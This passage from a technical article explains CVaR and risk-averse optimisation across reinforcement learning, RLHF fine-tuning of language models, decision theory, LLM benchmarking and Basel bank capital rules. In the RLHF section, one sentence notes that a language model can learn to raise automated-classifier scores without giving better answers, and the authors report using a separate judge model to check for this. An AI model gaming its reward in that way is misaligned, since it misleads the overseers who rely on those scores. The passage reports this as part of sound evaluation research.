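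The method is sensitive to the minimum cap. In both mazes, setting the minimum to the theoretically correct quantile worked worse than setting it lower. Mead and colleagues think that a high cap draws the agent to the short path before it discovers the detour, while a low cap makes it initially indifferent to path length, so it explores more. In a simulated moon landing, choosing a suitable minimum required first training an ordinary agent for 400,000 steps.

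### When the best action depends on past rewards

An agent that maximises its average return can ignore the rewards it has already collected, because they add the same amount to every option. An agent that maximises CVaR has to take them into account. Suppose an agent first receives either 0 or 6 points, with equal probability, and then chooses between a certain 4 points and a gamble that gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. Each plan has four equally likely outcomes.

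| Plan | Possible totals | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never gamble | 4, 4, 10, 10 | 4 |
| Always gamble | 0, 10, 6, 16 | 3 |
| Gamble only after 0 | 0, 10, 10, 10 | 5 |
| Gamble only after 6 | 4, 4, 6, 16 | 4 |

The best plan is to gamble after 0 and take the certain points after 6, although the choice is otherwise the same. An agent that sees only the current choice can't follow this plan.

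The plan also stops looking best once the agent has started. Suppose the agent gets 0 and then recalculates its CVaR at α = 0.5 for the remaining step. The certain option is worth 4 and the gamble is worth 0, the average of its worst half, so the agent abandons the plan and takes the certain option. This is called time inconsistency. The agent's preference changes even though it knew from the start that it might get 0. The original plan accepted the gamble's bad outcome after 0 because it occurred in only a quarter of all episodes, but it now occurs in half of those that remain possible.

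Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on dynamic programming, which finds the best last action for every situation, then the best action before that, and so on back to the start. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that CVaR is easy to work with computationally for single decisions, but that dynamic programming fails when CVaR is applied to sequences of decisions.

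The standard solution, which Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011, is to add the running total of rewards to the agent's description of its situation. Dynamic programming then works again for a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 10 in the example, the agent maximises the average of its total capped at 10. After 0, this average is 5 for the gamble and 4 for the certain option. After 6, it is 8 for the gamble and 10 for the certain option. The agent therefore gambles after 0 and takes the certain option after 6, which is the best plan. It still has to search for the right threshold, and the running total can take so many values that the calculation becomes slow. Mead and colleagues include the running total in what their agent observes. Tamar and colleagues' Tetris controller did not use it but still learned sensible behaviour.

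### CVaR of the total or CVaR at every step

Another way to avoid time inconsistency is to change the objective from static CVaR, the kind used so far, to dynamic CVaR. Static CVaR applies to the total return, while dynamic CVaR applies at every step to the CVaR values calculated for the next step. According to earlier work cited in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020), the only time-consistent risk measures are those that apply a static measure repeatedly in this way.

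Dynamic CVaR can be far more pessimistic than static CVaR. In the example, the plan with the best static CVaR has a dynamic CVaR of 0. After 0, the plan takes the gamble, which dynamic CVaR values at 0. After 6, it takes the certain points, for a total of 10. The worst half of those two possibilities is 0, so the agent in effect plans for the worst half of the worst half. Over ten steps at α = 0.5, dynamic CVaR can weight one sequence of events as if it were 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as it really is.

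Dynamic CVaR is also hard to explain to an operator, because a value of 0 isn't the average over any stated share of episodes. Static CVaR is the better measure if the operator cares about how often and how badly whole drives or games go wrong.

Some algorithms choose, at each step, the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) cites examples by Lim and Malik in which such algorithms converge to neither the best static policy nor the best dynamic one.

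### An adversary with a limited budget

CVaR over episodes, like CVaR over test scenarios, assumes an adversary that can make any episode up to 1/α times as likely. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) shows that this adversary acts by multiplying the environment's transition probabilities at each step, for instance by making a car in front twice as likely to brake. The product of its multipliers along any episode can't exceed a budget η. The paper proves that an agent's average cost against the worst such adversary equals its CVaR at α = 1/η.

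At α = 0.05 the budget is 20. The adversary could double the probability of each of four unlucky events in one episode, since 2⁴ = 16, but not of five, since 2⁵ = 32. It could instead use the whole budget to make one event 20 times as likely.

The equality holds because an episode's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities. Multiplying the steps' probabilities therefore multiplies the episode's probability by the product of the multipliers. Conversely, any permitted reweighting of whole episodes can be split into changes at each step, if those changes are allowed to depend on what has happened so far.

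In the two-step example, the adversary has a budget of 2. It can make the agent certain to get 0 at first or certain to lose the gamble that follows, but not both. Either way, the best plan averages 5, which is its static CVaR. The adversary behind dynamic CVaR gets a new budget of 2 at each step, so it can do both and bring the average down to 0.

This result gives developers a second reason to use CVaR. A simulator never matches the real world exactly, and a policy with a high CVaR will still perform reasonably well if some of the simulator's probabilities are wrong. This holds only for errors within the budget, and it doesn't cover events that have zero probability in the simulator.

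### Why the budget can't guide the agent

Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that tracks the adversary's remaining budget instead of the rewards so far. If the adversary starts with a budget of 4 and doubles the probability of the first event, it has a budget of 2 left, which corresponds to α = 0.5 for the rest of the episode. The remaining α always lies between 0 and 1, so it is more convenient to track than a running total. For a fixed policy, this decomposition gives the correct CVaR. Chow and colleagues then let the agent choose the best action for each combination of situation and remaining budget, and stated that this gave the best policy. Several later papers built on their algorithm, including work on planning the movements of automated vehicles.

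Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the claim is false. In their counterexample, with α = 0.5, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. State 2 always pays 10. In state 1, the agent can choose a guaranteed 0 or a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

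If the agent takes the certain 0, its CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half of its outcomes consists of the losses of 50, which occur 20% of the time, and enough of the 10s to make up the other 30%, for an average of −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The error arises because the decomposition lets the agent choose its action after seeing how much weight the adversary has put on state 1. If the adversary puts all its weight there, it has doubled the state's probability and used up its budget. The gamble is then worth its ordinary average of 40, and the agent takes it. To avoid this, the adversary puts only 0.6 of the weight on state 1, where the gamble and the certain option are then both worth 0. The remaining 0.4 falls on state 2, so the total is 0.4 × 10 = 4. A real agent can't see the adversary's choice, because the adversary is only a way of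 describing the worst half of the agent's outcomes. The agent has to choose one action for state 1, and that action is evaluated under the weights that are worst for it.

In the earlier game between an evaluator and an adversary, mixing systems meant the order of moves didn't matter. Mixing actions doesn't help here, because CVaR over single episodes lets the adversary reweight the agent's random choices too.

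Dividing the possible values of α more finely takes more computation but doesn't remove the error. The budgeted-adversary result is still correct because it describes the CVaR of a given policy. Methods that track the running total are also unaffected.

Hau and colleagues proved that the same approach works for VaR. Its decomposition takes a maximum over tail levels, whereas CVaR's takes a minimum, and swapping the order of two maximums doesn't change the result. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, used this to speed up CVaR training. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles up to α, so they added a second gradient that improves those quantiles using every episode, including the successful ones. Both gradients target the same objective, and the weight on the second can shrink to zero during training.

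Luo and Delage compared their method with return capping in a maze where the short path crossed a square with a highly variable reward. At α = 0.1, return capping learned to reach the goal but didn't find the safe path in every one of its ten runs, while their method consistently did. Their method also had the highest CVaR in a simulated moon landing and a pole-balancing task. They had altered all three tasks to make cautious behaviour easy to recognise, so the results are weak evidence about tasks where the safe choice is less obvious. They also implemented return capping with a simpler learning algorithm than Mead and colleagues had used. They have no proof that their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

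### Training in many simulated environments

Developers can also vary the simulator. EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, trained simulated robots under many combinations of physical properties such as mass and friction. It updated the policy using only the worst-performing fraction of episodes, so that the policy would still work if the real robot differed from the simulated one. This is the plain CVaR approach, with the simulator also chosen at random.

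Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, apply CVaR to a much smaller set of possibilities. They start with Plan-R1, an existing planner for self-driving cars, and a model that predicts how surrounding traffic will move. They train the traffic model to make one or two nearby vehicles cause trouble, for example by boxing in the planner's car. To measure how much each of these vehicles contributes, they replay the scene with that vehicle behaving normally and compare the results. They then freeze the traffic model and train the planner against it.

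Each training scene has two attack branches, one with a single attacker and one that adds a second. A classifier estimates the probability p that the second attacker would make things worse. The single-attacker branch gets probability 1 − p, and the two-attacker branch gets p. The loss in each branch is the planner's regret, here measured against the original planner under the same attack.

With two branches, the sort-and-fill rule gives the branch with the higher regret a CVaR weight of q/α or 1, whichever is smaller, where q is that branch's probability. The other branch gets the rest. For example, if the two-attacker branch has the higher regret and a probability of 0.2, its weight is 0.4 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 0.2.

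Separate terms in the training objective penalise the planner for driving worse than the original planner in normal traffic or behaving very differently from it. Nie and colleagues tested what each part contributed on the nuPlan driving benchmark, which has a maximum score of 100. In the hard test below, other vehicles follow recorded paths, and in the random test they react to the planner.

| Planner | Hard scenes | Random scenes |
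|---|---|---|
| Original (Plan-R1) | 77.45 | 90.04 |
| Full method | 80.05 | 90.71 |
| Average regret instead of CVaR | 76.80 | 90.60 |
| No protection for normal driving | 80.20 | 88.60 |

Without CVaR, the whole gain on hard scenes disappeared. A second version without CVaR weighting scored 77.40, also no better than the original. The gap from the full method is large compared with that method's standard deviation of 0.40 between training runs. The protection for normal driving kept average performance from falling. Removing it lowered scores on random scenes by about two points, with almost no gain on hard ones.

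The score rose from 56.64 to 58.74 on InterPlan, a benchmark of difficult interactions with other road users, and from 34.89 to 40.70 on a set of rare situations. CVaR here covers only the two attacks within each scene, so it doesn't direct training towards the most dangerous scenes. All the tests were simulations, and the traffic model can only produce attacks that resemble the driving it has learned.

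### Fine-tuning language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The language model then learns to give answers with high predicted rewards. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the original model. For a prompt x and answer y, the quantity it maximises on average is

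G = r(x, y) − β ln[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

where r is the predicted reward, π and π₀ are the answer's probabilities under the new and original models, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Risk-averse RLHF, which Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the average reward over a prompt's possible answers with CVaR. In training, the model gives several answers to a prompt and learns from those with the lowest rewards. The objective then averages the CVaRs over all prompts, so it targets prompts that the model usually handles well but sometimes badly. Unlike the evaluations that take CVaR over prompts, it gives no extra weight to a prompt that the model always handles badly.

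Each model trained this way has a fixed α. A medical service might want a small α and a creative-writing tool a large one, which would mean training and storing two models. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues instead train one model that takes α as an input. During training, they draw α at random from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A small extra network predicts the Rockafellar–Uryasev threshold for each prompt and α. Training lowers the threshold when more than a fraction α of the answers fall below it and raises it when fewer do.

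Stating α in the prompt gave weak control over the model's behaviour. It worked better to store five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers and let a separate small network mix them according to α. This required about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than a single fixed-α model.

The main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The three benchmarks measure harmful answers to unsafe requests, the positivity of film reviews completed by the model, and the toxicity of its continuations of web text. The table shows CVaR at two values of α that the conditioned model wasn't trained on. Higher values are better throughout, and CVaR at α = 0.8 is close to average performance.

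| Model | Harm, α = 0.2 | Harm, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 | Toxicity, α = 0.2 | Toxicity, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.460 | −0.400 |
| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Conditioned on α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

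Training on a small tail greatly improved the worst answers. On film reviews, the model trained at α = 0.9 had a worse tail than the model before fine-tuning, even though its near-average score was much better. Ordinary RLHF, which corresponds to α = 1, could also make the tail worse.

The effect on average performance varied by benchmark. On film reviews, the model trained on the worst tenth of outcomes (α = 0.1) scored 0.79 at α = 0.8, compared with 0.89 for the model trained at α = 0.9. But scores on this benchmark had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across five training runs, so the true difference could be much larger or close to zero. On the other two benchmarks, the model trained at α = 0.1 scored slightly higher even at α = 0.8. In theory, the model trained at α = 0.9 should do at least about as well at α = 0.8, so its lower scores suggest that training didn't find the best policy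 for its objective.

These results weaken the case for an adjustable α when the goal is to reduce harm. On the harm benchmark, the model fixed at α = 0.1 scored within 0.06 of the conditioned model at all four unseen values of α, so an operator would lose almost nothing by using it at every α. The adjustment matters more on film reviews, where the fixed model does worse at large α. Picking the best of five fixed models for each α also gave nearly the same scores as the conditioned model, whose main advantage is that it replaces five models with one.

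The scores come from automated classifiers, and a model can learn to raise its scores without giving better answers. Liu and colleagues therefore had another language model, Gemma 4 31B, judge the answers for safety. On the harm benchmark, models trained specifically for each α won 52% to 56% of comparisons with the conditioned model, while the best of the five fixed models won 41% to 47%. The paper reports similar results for fine-tuned versions of Pythia-2.8B and Llama 3.1 8B. None of the three benchmarks measures whether an answer is useful.

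## Reasons for and against weighting the worst cases

CVaR gives no weight to most of a system's results, so an evaluator needs a reason to use it. Some reasons come from mathematicians, who have listed properties that any sensible measure of risk should have. Others come from economists and philosophers, who have asked whether a rational person could choose between gambles this way.

### The four coherence axioms

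The four axioms that Artzner and colleagues set for a coherent risk measure are easiest to state for losses, where a higher risk is worse:

- Monotonicity: if one system's loss is at least as high as another's in every scenario, its risk is at least as high. A system that does no better anywhere can't get a better rating.
- Translation invariance: adding the same amount to every loss adds that amount to the risk. Moving the zero point of the scale therefore can't change a ranking.
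- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk. It makes no difference whether the evaluator marks tests out of 1 or out of 100.
- Subadditivity: if two losses add up in each scenario, the risk of the total is no more than the sum of the two separate risks. An evaluator who tests two components separately can add their risks to get a safe upper limit for the whole system.

The mean loss and the maximum loss are also coherent, so the axioms don't single out CVaR. They do rule out VaR, which fails subadditivity. Suppose an agent has two independent faults, each with a 4% chance of causing a loss of 1 in any run. At α = 0.05:

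| | First fault | Second fault | Sum | Both faults together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.032 |

Each fault alone affects less than 5% of runs, so its VaR is zero. At least one fault occurs in 7.84% of runs, so the VaR of the pair is 1. CVaR is the average loss over the worst 5% of runs. For a single fault, these are the 4% of runs with a loss of 1 and another 1% with no loss, so the CVaR is 0.8. For both faults together, they are the 0.16% of runs with a loss of 2 and another 4.84% with a loss of 1, so the CVaR is 1.032.

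A developer who reported VaR component by component could make a very unreliable system look safe. With twenty such faults, every component would have a VaR of zero, but 56% of runs would go wrong.

CVaR is subadditive because the weights that maximize the total loss are also permitted for each part, and each part's own worst weights give a loss at least as high.

Evaluators do not always want subadditivity. If one fault disables the backup for another, the two together may do far more harm than the sum of what each would do alone, and adding the separate risks no longer gives a safe limit. Insurers object for a different reason. As *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* shows, a merger can increase the risk of a shortfall when regulators use a subadditive rule to set the capital that firms must hold. This objection matters much less for comparing test results than for setting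 reserves.

Artzner and colleagues also showed that every coherent measure is the highest average loss over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains all the weights within the cap. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) describes strong connections between this theory and the theory of preferences under risk and uncertainty. Two economists had derived the same kind of formula from preferences 13 years before the coherence paper.

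### Doubt about how often scenarios occur

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 balls, but the bettor isn't told how many are black. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within either urn, but prefer any bet on urn A to any bet on urn B.

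No single probability can explain this. If black has probability p in urn B, the bets for and against it have expected winnings of 100p and 100(1 − p) dollars. These add up to $100, so they can't both be less than the $50 expected from urn A.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people know too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. Someone who thinks that 40% to 60% of the balls in urn B are black would value either bet on it at $40, if each extra dollar is worth the same to them. CVaR gives the same $40 if the two colours have equal base weights and α = 5/6, which caps each colour's weight at 0.6.

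They proved that a person chooses in this way exactly when their preferences satisfy five axioms. Three of them are standard: the person can rank all the options consistently, small changes in probability don't cause jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every state of the world is at least as good overall. The other two are more distinctive:

- Certainty independence: if a person prefers f to g, they still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an option that gives the same result in every state.
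- Uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The second axiom allows for hedging. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50. In the earlier example, splitting requests between systems X and Y raised the guaranteed score for the same reason.

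This is a good argument for CVaR when an operator doesn't know how often each scenario will occur in use. But the theorem only proves that some set of distributions exists, not that the set should allow every scenario to become up to 1/α times as common. An operator who has measured the share of medical questions to within 1%, but knows almost nothing about how common a new kind of request will be, should let the new request's share vary much more than the medical share.

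### Aversion to bad outcomes at known frequencies

CVaR can also describe someone who knows all the probabilities but cares more about the bad outcomes. In expected utility theory, a person is averse to risk only if extra money is worth less to them the more they have. Menahem Yaari thought aversion to risk and the declining value of extra money were different attitudes, and in 1987 he published a "dual theory" that separates them. It transforms the probabilities instead of the outcomes, the reverse of expected utility theory.

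For scores between 0 and 1, the value of a system in this theory is the area under f(P(score > t)) as t goes from 0 to 1. As the Experimental Economics Center (2006) states the theorem, f can be any continuous function that never decreases. CVaR uses

f(p) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α).

If scores are only 0 or 1, this is the pass/fail formula again, with p as the pass rate.

Yaari replaced the usual independence axiom with one about mixing results by rank, in which the worst result of one option is averaged with the worst result of the other, the second worst with the second worst, and so on. CVaR satisfies this axiom. Wang and Zitikis (2020) note that it is additive for comonotonic risks, which rise and fall together. Systems A and B, from the original ten-scenario example, have the same order of scenarios from best to worst. An even mixture of them therefore has a CVaR at α = 0.2 of 0.3625,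 halfway between their separate values of 0.15 and 0.575. Hedging between two systems with the same order of scenarios gives no improvement over the average of their CVaRs.

Lecture slides from Duke University (2024) describe a more general theory, rank-dependent utility, which transforms both outcomes and probabilities. The slides include a theorem by Chew, Karni and Safra that such preferences are risk averse exactly when both transformations are concave, where the probability transformation applies to the probability of scoring at or below each level. CVaR meets this condition because it leaves outcomes unchanged and turns a cumulative probability F into F/α, capped at 1.

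Lara Buchak has argued that it can be rational to give the worst cases extra weight. In an example from *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Alice and Bob both prefer a certain $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to treat them alike, by giving both a utility function that flattens out as the amount of money rises.

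Buchak instead gives each person a risk function r. The value of a gamble with two outcomes is the utility of the worse one, plus r(p) times the extra utility of the better one, where p is the probability of getting the better one. With r(p) = p², the coin toss is worth $25 to someone like Bob. CVaR is the case where r is the function f above. The coin toss is then worth $37.50 at α = 0.8 and nothing at α = 0.5 or below. Buchak is clear that r is a person's attitude to accepting a risk of something worse for a chance of something better, not a belief that things will go badly.

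Buchak also relies on a theorem that Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however wealthy they were. If the only reason is that their utility function flattens as they get richer, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large, which almost nobody would do. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt agrees that the theorem strongly suggests that utility functions alone can't explain plausible levels of risk aversion, and examines whether one risk function can apply to all of a person's decisions.

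This argument supports weighting bad outcomes more heavily, but not the values of α that evaluators use. Someone who maximises CVaR at α = 0.8 would reject Rabin's small bet and accept the large one once the possible gain exceeds $1,667. At α = 0.05, they would reject an even chance of losing $100 or winning a prize, however large the prize, which is as implausible as the behaviour that expected utility implies under Rabin's theorem.

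Bob also gets only one toss of the coin. An operator who receives a million requests, and knows how often each kind occurs, will get very nearly the average result, and so faces little of the risk that worries Bob. The operator could still care about the worst results because different people bear them. This concern is about fairness, but the same mathematics applies. *Yaari dual theory without the completeness axiom* covers orderings that economists use to rank both gambles by risk and income distributions by inequality.

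### How the reason affects the calculation

An operator can tell which reason applies by asking what they would do if they knew the exact frequency of every scenario. If they would switch to the mean, they are weighting the worst cases because they are unsure of the frequencies, and they should raise α towards 1 as they collect data on real use. If they would keep the same α, they are doing it because they are averse to bad outcomes, and more data on frequencies shouldn't change α.

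The two reasons can also require applying CVaR to different sets of results. An evaluator who is unsure about the mix of requests should apply it to scenario averages, because they can measure the system's own randomness by repeating each scenario. If the evaluator is instead averse to bad outcomes, they should usually apply it to single runs.

### Adding the same scenarios to both systems

Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, a person who prefers f to g should still prefer f when both are mixed with the same third option, whether or not that option's outcome is certain. CVaR violates this axiom. Adding 22 easy scenarios on which A and B both scored 0.95 put A ahead of B at α = 0.2, although the new scenarios gave no reason to prefer either system.

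Defenders of the axiom say that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. Violations also lead to the time inconsistency that complicates the training of agents. The usual reply is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953, here with Buchak's amounts:

| Gamble | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 90% | – | 10% |
| L2 | 89% | 11% | – |
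| L3 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| L4 | – | 100% | – |

Most people prefer L1 to L2 but L4 to L3. No utility function can produce both preferences, because L3 and L4 are L1 and L2 with an 89% chance of $1 million in place of an 89% chance of nothing. Buchak considers both preferences rational, since only L4 guarantees a large sum.

CVaR doesn't produce this pattern either. It prefers L1 to L2 only if α is above 0.9, because otherwise the $5 million lies outside the tail. But when α is above 0.9, CVaR treats the 89% that the two pairs share just as expected utility does for these gambles, so its choice in one pair determines its choice in the other. The Allais case shows that some sensible people violate independence, but not in the way CVaR does.

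An evaluator who is unsure about only part of the mix can avoid the problem with A and B. If the 22 easy scenarios are certain to make up 22/32 of use, the adversary should be allowed to reweight only the other ten. The overall score is then 0.70 for A and 0.83 for B, and the order stays the same however many easy scenarios they share.

### Making severe harm count through the loss scale

Expected utility can also penalise severe failures if the evaluator assigns them larger losses before taking an ordinary average. If the loss is the square of the distance from a perfect score, A averages 0.152 and B averages 0.096, so B ranks higher, as it does by CVaR at α = 0.2. Every scenario affects the average, and adding scenarios on which both systems score the same cannot reverse their order.

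When the frequencies are known, this is the better method for most evaluations.

However, rescaling losses can't account for doubt about frequencies. Every bet in Ellsberg's experiment pays either $100 or nothing, so no rescaling of the money explains why people avoid urn B. Rescaling also has no effect on pass/fail tests, which have only two outcomes. An evaluator can rescale losses and then take CVaR, as Abhishek and colleagues did after stretching the top of their harm scale, but this gives severe harm extra weight twice.

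### Improvements outside the tail

Suppose system D matches B in its two worst scenarios, with scores of 0.55 and 0.60, but scores 1 in the other eight. D's mean is 0.915 and B's is 0.70, yet both have a CVaR of 0.575 at α = 0.2. CVaR satisfies monotonicity, which rules out ranking D below B but allows this tie.

In Buchak's theory, the risk function r determines whether a better chance of a good outcome must improve a gamble. The better chance can't make the gamble worse if r never decreases, and it must make the gamble better if r always increases. CVaR's r never decreases, but it stays at zero for every probability up to 1 − α, so it doesn't always increase. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) describes a version of the theory in which r must always increase, which excludes CVaR.

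Using the mean to break ties would put D first, but exact ties are rare. If D's lowest score were 0.54, its CVaR would be 0.57, and it would rank below B despite scoring far better in eight scenarios. A blend of the mean and CVaR solves this because it gives every scenario some weight. If the mean and CVaR each count for half, the weights on the ten scenarios lie between 0.05 and 0.30.

A blend of the mean and CVaR can also reproduce the Allais preferences. For someone who values money linearly, a weight of 20% on the mean and 80% on CVaR at α = 0.05 makes L1 worth $100,000 and L2 worth $22,000, while L3 is worth $918,000 and L4 $1 million.

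### Calibration

A forecasting model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) argue in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk* that training on CVaR improves calibration for cases in the tail but worsens it for the others.

Suppose an event occurs in 10% of cases and a model has no information about which ones. A forecast of 10% minimises the average squared error. At α = 0.1, though, CVaR averages only the worst 10% of cases, which at that forecast are the ones where the event occurs, each with an error of 0.81. Raising the forecast lowers CVaR until the forecast reaches 50%, where every case has an error of 0.25. CVaR training therefore produces a forecast five times too high. This is a sensible hedge if the true rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, but a bad forecast if the rate is known to be 10%.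 Taking CVaR over groups of cases with the same information, instead of over single cases, would bring the forecast back to 10%.

Verma and colleagues derive their result by splitting CVaR into average errors, tail errors and errors outside the tail, the last with a minus sign. The average also includes the errors outside the tail, and the two contributions cancel exactly, so CVaR does not depend on those errors. Calibration outside the tail may therefore get worse, but making it worse does not improve the objective.

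In a simulation of a rare disease, CVaR training reduced the calibration error from 21.08% to 7.53% among patients with the disease and from 6.44% to 3.67% overall, so this simulation doesn't show a trade-off between the two.

### Other ways to weight bad results

Spectral measures, which include CVaR and the blend, weight each result by its rank and never give a worse result less weight than a better one. Buchak's r(p) = p² gives another spectral measure. Its score is the average result from drawing two scenarios at random, with replacement, and keeping the worse one, which is easy to explain to an operator.

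The entropic measure is −(1/θ) ln of the average of e^(−θs), where s is the score and a larger θ gives bad results more weight. It ranks systems exactly as expected utility does with an exponential utility function. The adversary can choose any weights, but incurs a penalty proportional to their KL divergence from the base weights.

The table compares these measures, using the version of D whose lowest score is 0.54.

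| Measure | A | B | D | Can shared scenarios reverse a ranking? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.760 | 0.700 | 0.914 | No | Yes |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.575 | 0.570 | Yes | Yes |
| Half mean, half CVaR | 0.455 | 0.638 | 0.742 | Yes | Yes |
| Worse of two draws | 0.626 | 0.657 | 0.845 | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic, θ = 5 | 0.449 | 0.684 | 0.814 | No | No |

Only CVaR puts B ahead of D. The entropic measure isn't coherent because it fails positive homogeneity. If the evaluator marked the tests out of 100 and left θ at 5, A would get 10.5, barely above its minimum of 10, instead of 44.9.

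### Comparing systems at every tail fraction

With second-order stochastic dominance, evaluators can compare systems without choosing a single α. One system dominates another if its CVaR is at least as high at every α. Equivalently, everyone with an increasing, concave utility function would find it at least as good, so the condition also makes sense to people who reject CVaR in favor of expected utility. The first version of D, with a lowest score of 0.55, dominates B. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because their CVaR curves cross at α ≈ 0.63.

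Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, turned this condition into a ranking method. They list several measures that satisfy it when combined with the mean, including CVaR. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean does not satisfy it. If a system scores 0.5 in all ten scenarios and then improves to 1 in one of them, its mean minus its standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

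Because real systems rarely dominate one another, the method measures how far each pair is from dominance. It multiplies each system's CVaR by α, squares the gap between the two results at each α, and finds the share of the total that comes from values of α where the supposed winner is behind. For B over A, this share is 0.23. Nitsure and colleagues tried limits of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4, and B would count as almost dominating A under the last two. To avoid choosing a limit, they also ranked models by their average share against all the others, so each model's rank depends on which others are included.

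They first compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of how well an answer matched the expected one. They converted each measure to a percentile among all the models' answers and combined the percentiles into one score. Flan-T5 ranked close to last by dominance but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic that counts how often a model beats the others and ignores the margin.

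Nitsure and colleagues conclude that win rates are risky because they don't account for a model's failures. Their results support that conclusion but are weaker evidence for focusing on the tail, because Flan-T5 was also close to last by first-order dominance, which compares all the quantiles without giving the bad ones extra weight. Percentiles also discard much information about severity, since an answer's percentile depends on how many answers were worse, not on how bad it was.

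Their second test measured the toxicity of five models' continuations of about 20,000 prompts, half of them toxic. First- and second-order dominance gave the same ranking on the toxic and non-toxic prompts combined: MPT 30B was best, followed by Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. Scoring the prompt together with the continuation changed the ranking more than the choice of dominance test did, moving Falcon from fourth place to second.

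## Uses in finance, energy planning and other decisions

Banks use CVaR to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses, and reservoir operators use it to plan for drought. Researchers have also proposed it for certifying robots, choosing between teams of AI agents, and filtering a deployed language model's answers. In these settings, the score leads directly to a decision, and people can measure what they lose by being too cautious.

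### Bank capital

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together supervisors from most large economies and writes standards that each country then turns into law. For years its rules based the capital that banks must hold against trading losses on VaR at the 99% level, the loss that a bank should exceed only 1% of the time. *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) explains that the Committee gave this up because VaR can't capture how large the losses beyond that level are, and because using it encouraged banks to take risks there.

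The replacement is CVaR at the 97.5% level (α = 0.025), which the Committee calls expected shortfall. The Basel Committee (2016) confirmed the change in its revised framework. It had chosen 97.5% because CVaR at that level captures about as much risk as VaR at 99%. For normally distributed losses, the two measures are almost identical, with CVaR at 2.34 standard deviations and VaR at 2.33. For Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution, CVaR is 11% higher than VaR. The switch therefore barely affects the capital requirement for a bank whose losses are close to normally distributed, but raises it for a bank that occasionally loses a great deal.

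The Committee also expected CVaR to be more stable and often less sensitive to extreme outliers. The claim about outliers is doubtful as a general rule, because one very large loss raises a tail average but may leave a quantile unchanged.

The capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to calculate CVaR for its current portfolio as if markets were going through the worst 12 months since at least 2007. With 250 ten-day price changes, the worst 2.5% is 6.25 results, so the six largest losses each get a weight of 0.16 and the seventh gets 0.04. The ten-day periods can overlap, so all seven losses may come from a single crash.

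Many of today's risk factors have no price history going back to 2007, so the bank calculates the stressed figure with a smaller set of factors and scales it up. If CVaR with the smaller set is €80 million in the stress period and €25 million today, and today's CVaR with all the factors is €30 million, the result is €80 million × 30/25 = €96 million.

The rules also limit how much credit a bank gets for diversification, because correlations measured in calm markets can fail to hold in a crisis. The bank calculates one CVaR for all its risks together and another for each of five classes, such as interest rates and shares. It then averages the joint figure with the sum of the five. If the joint CVaR is €70 million and the separate ones add up to €100 million, the result is €85 million. Because CVaR is subadditive, the sum is never smaller than the joint figure, provided all the figures use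 the same data.

### Checking a forecast of the tail

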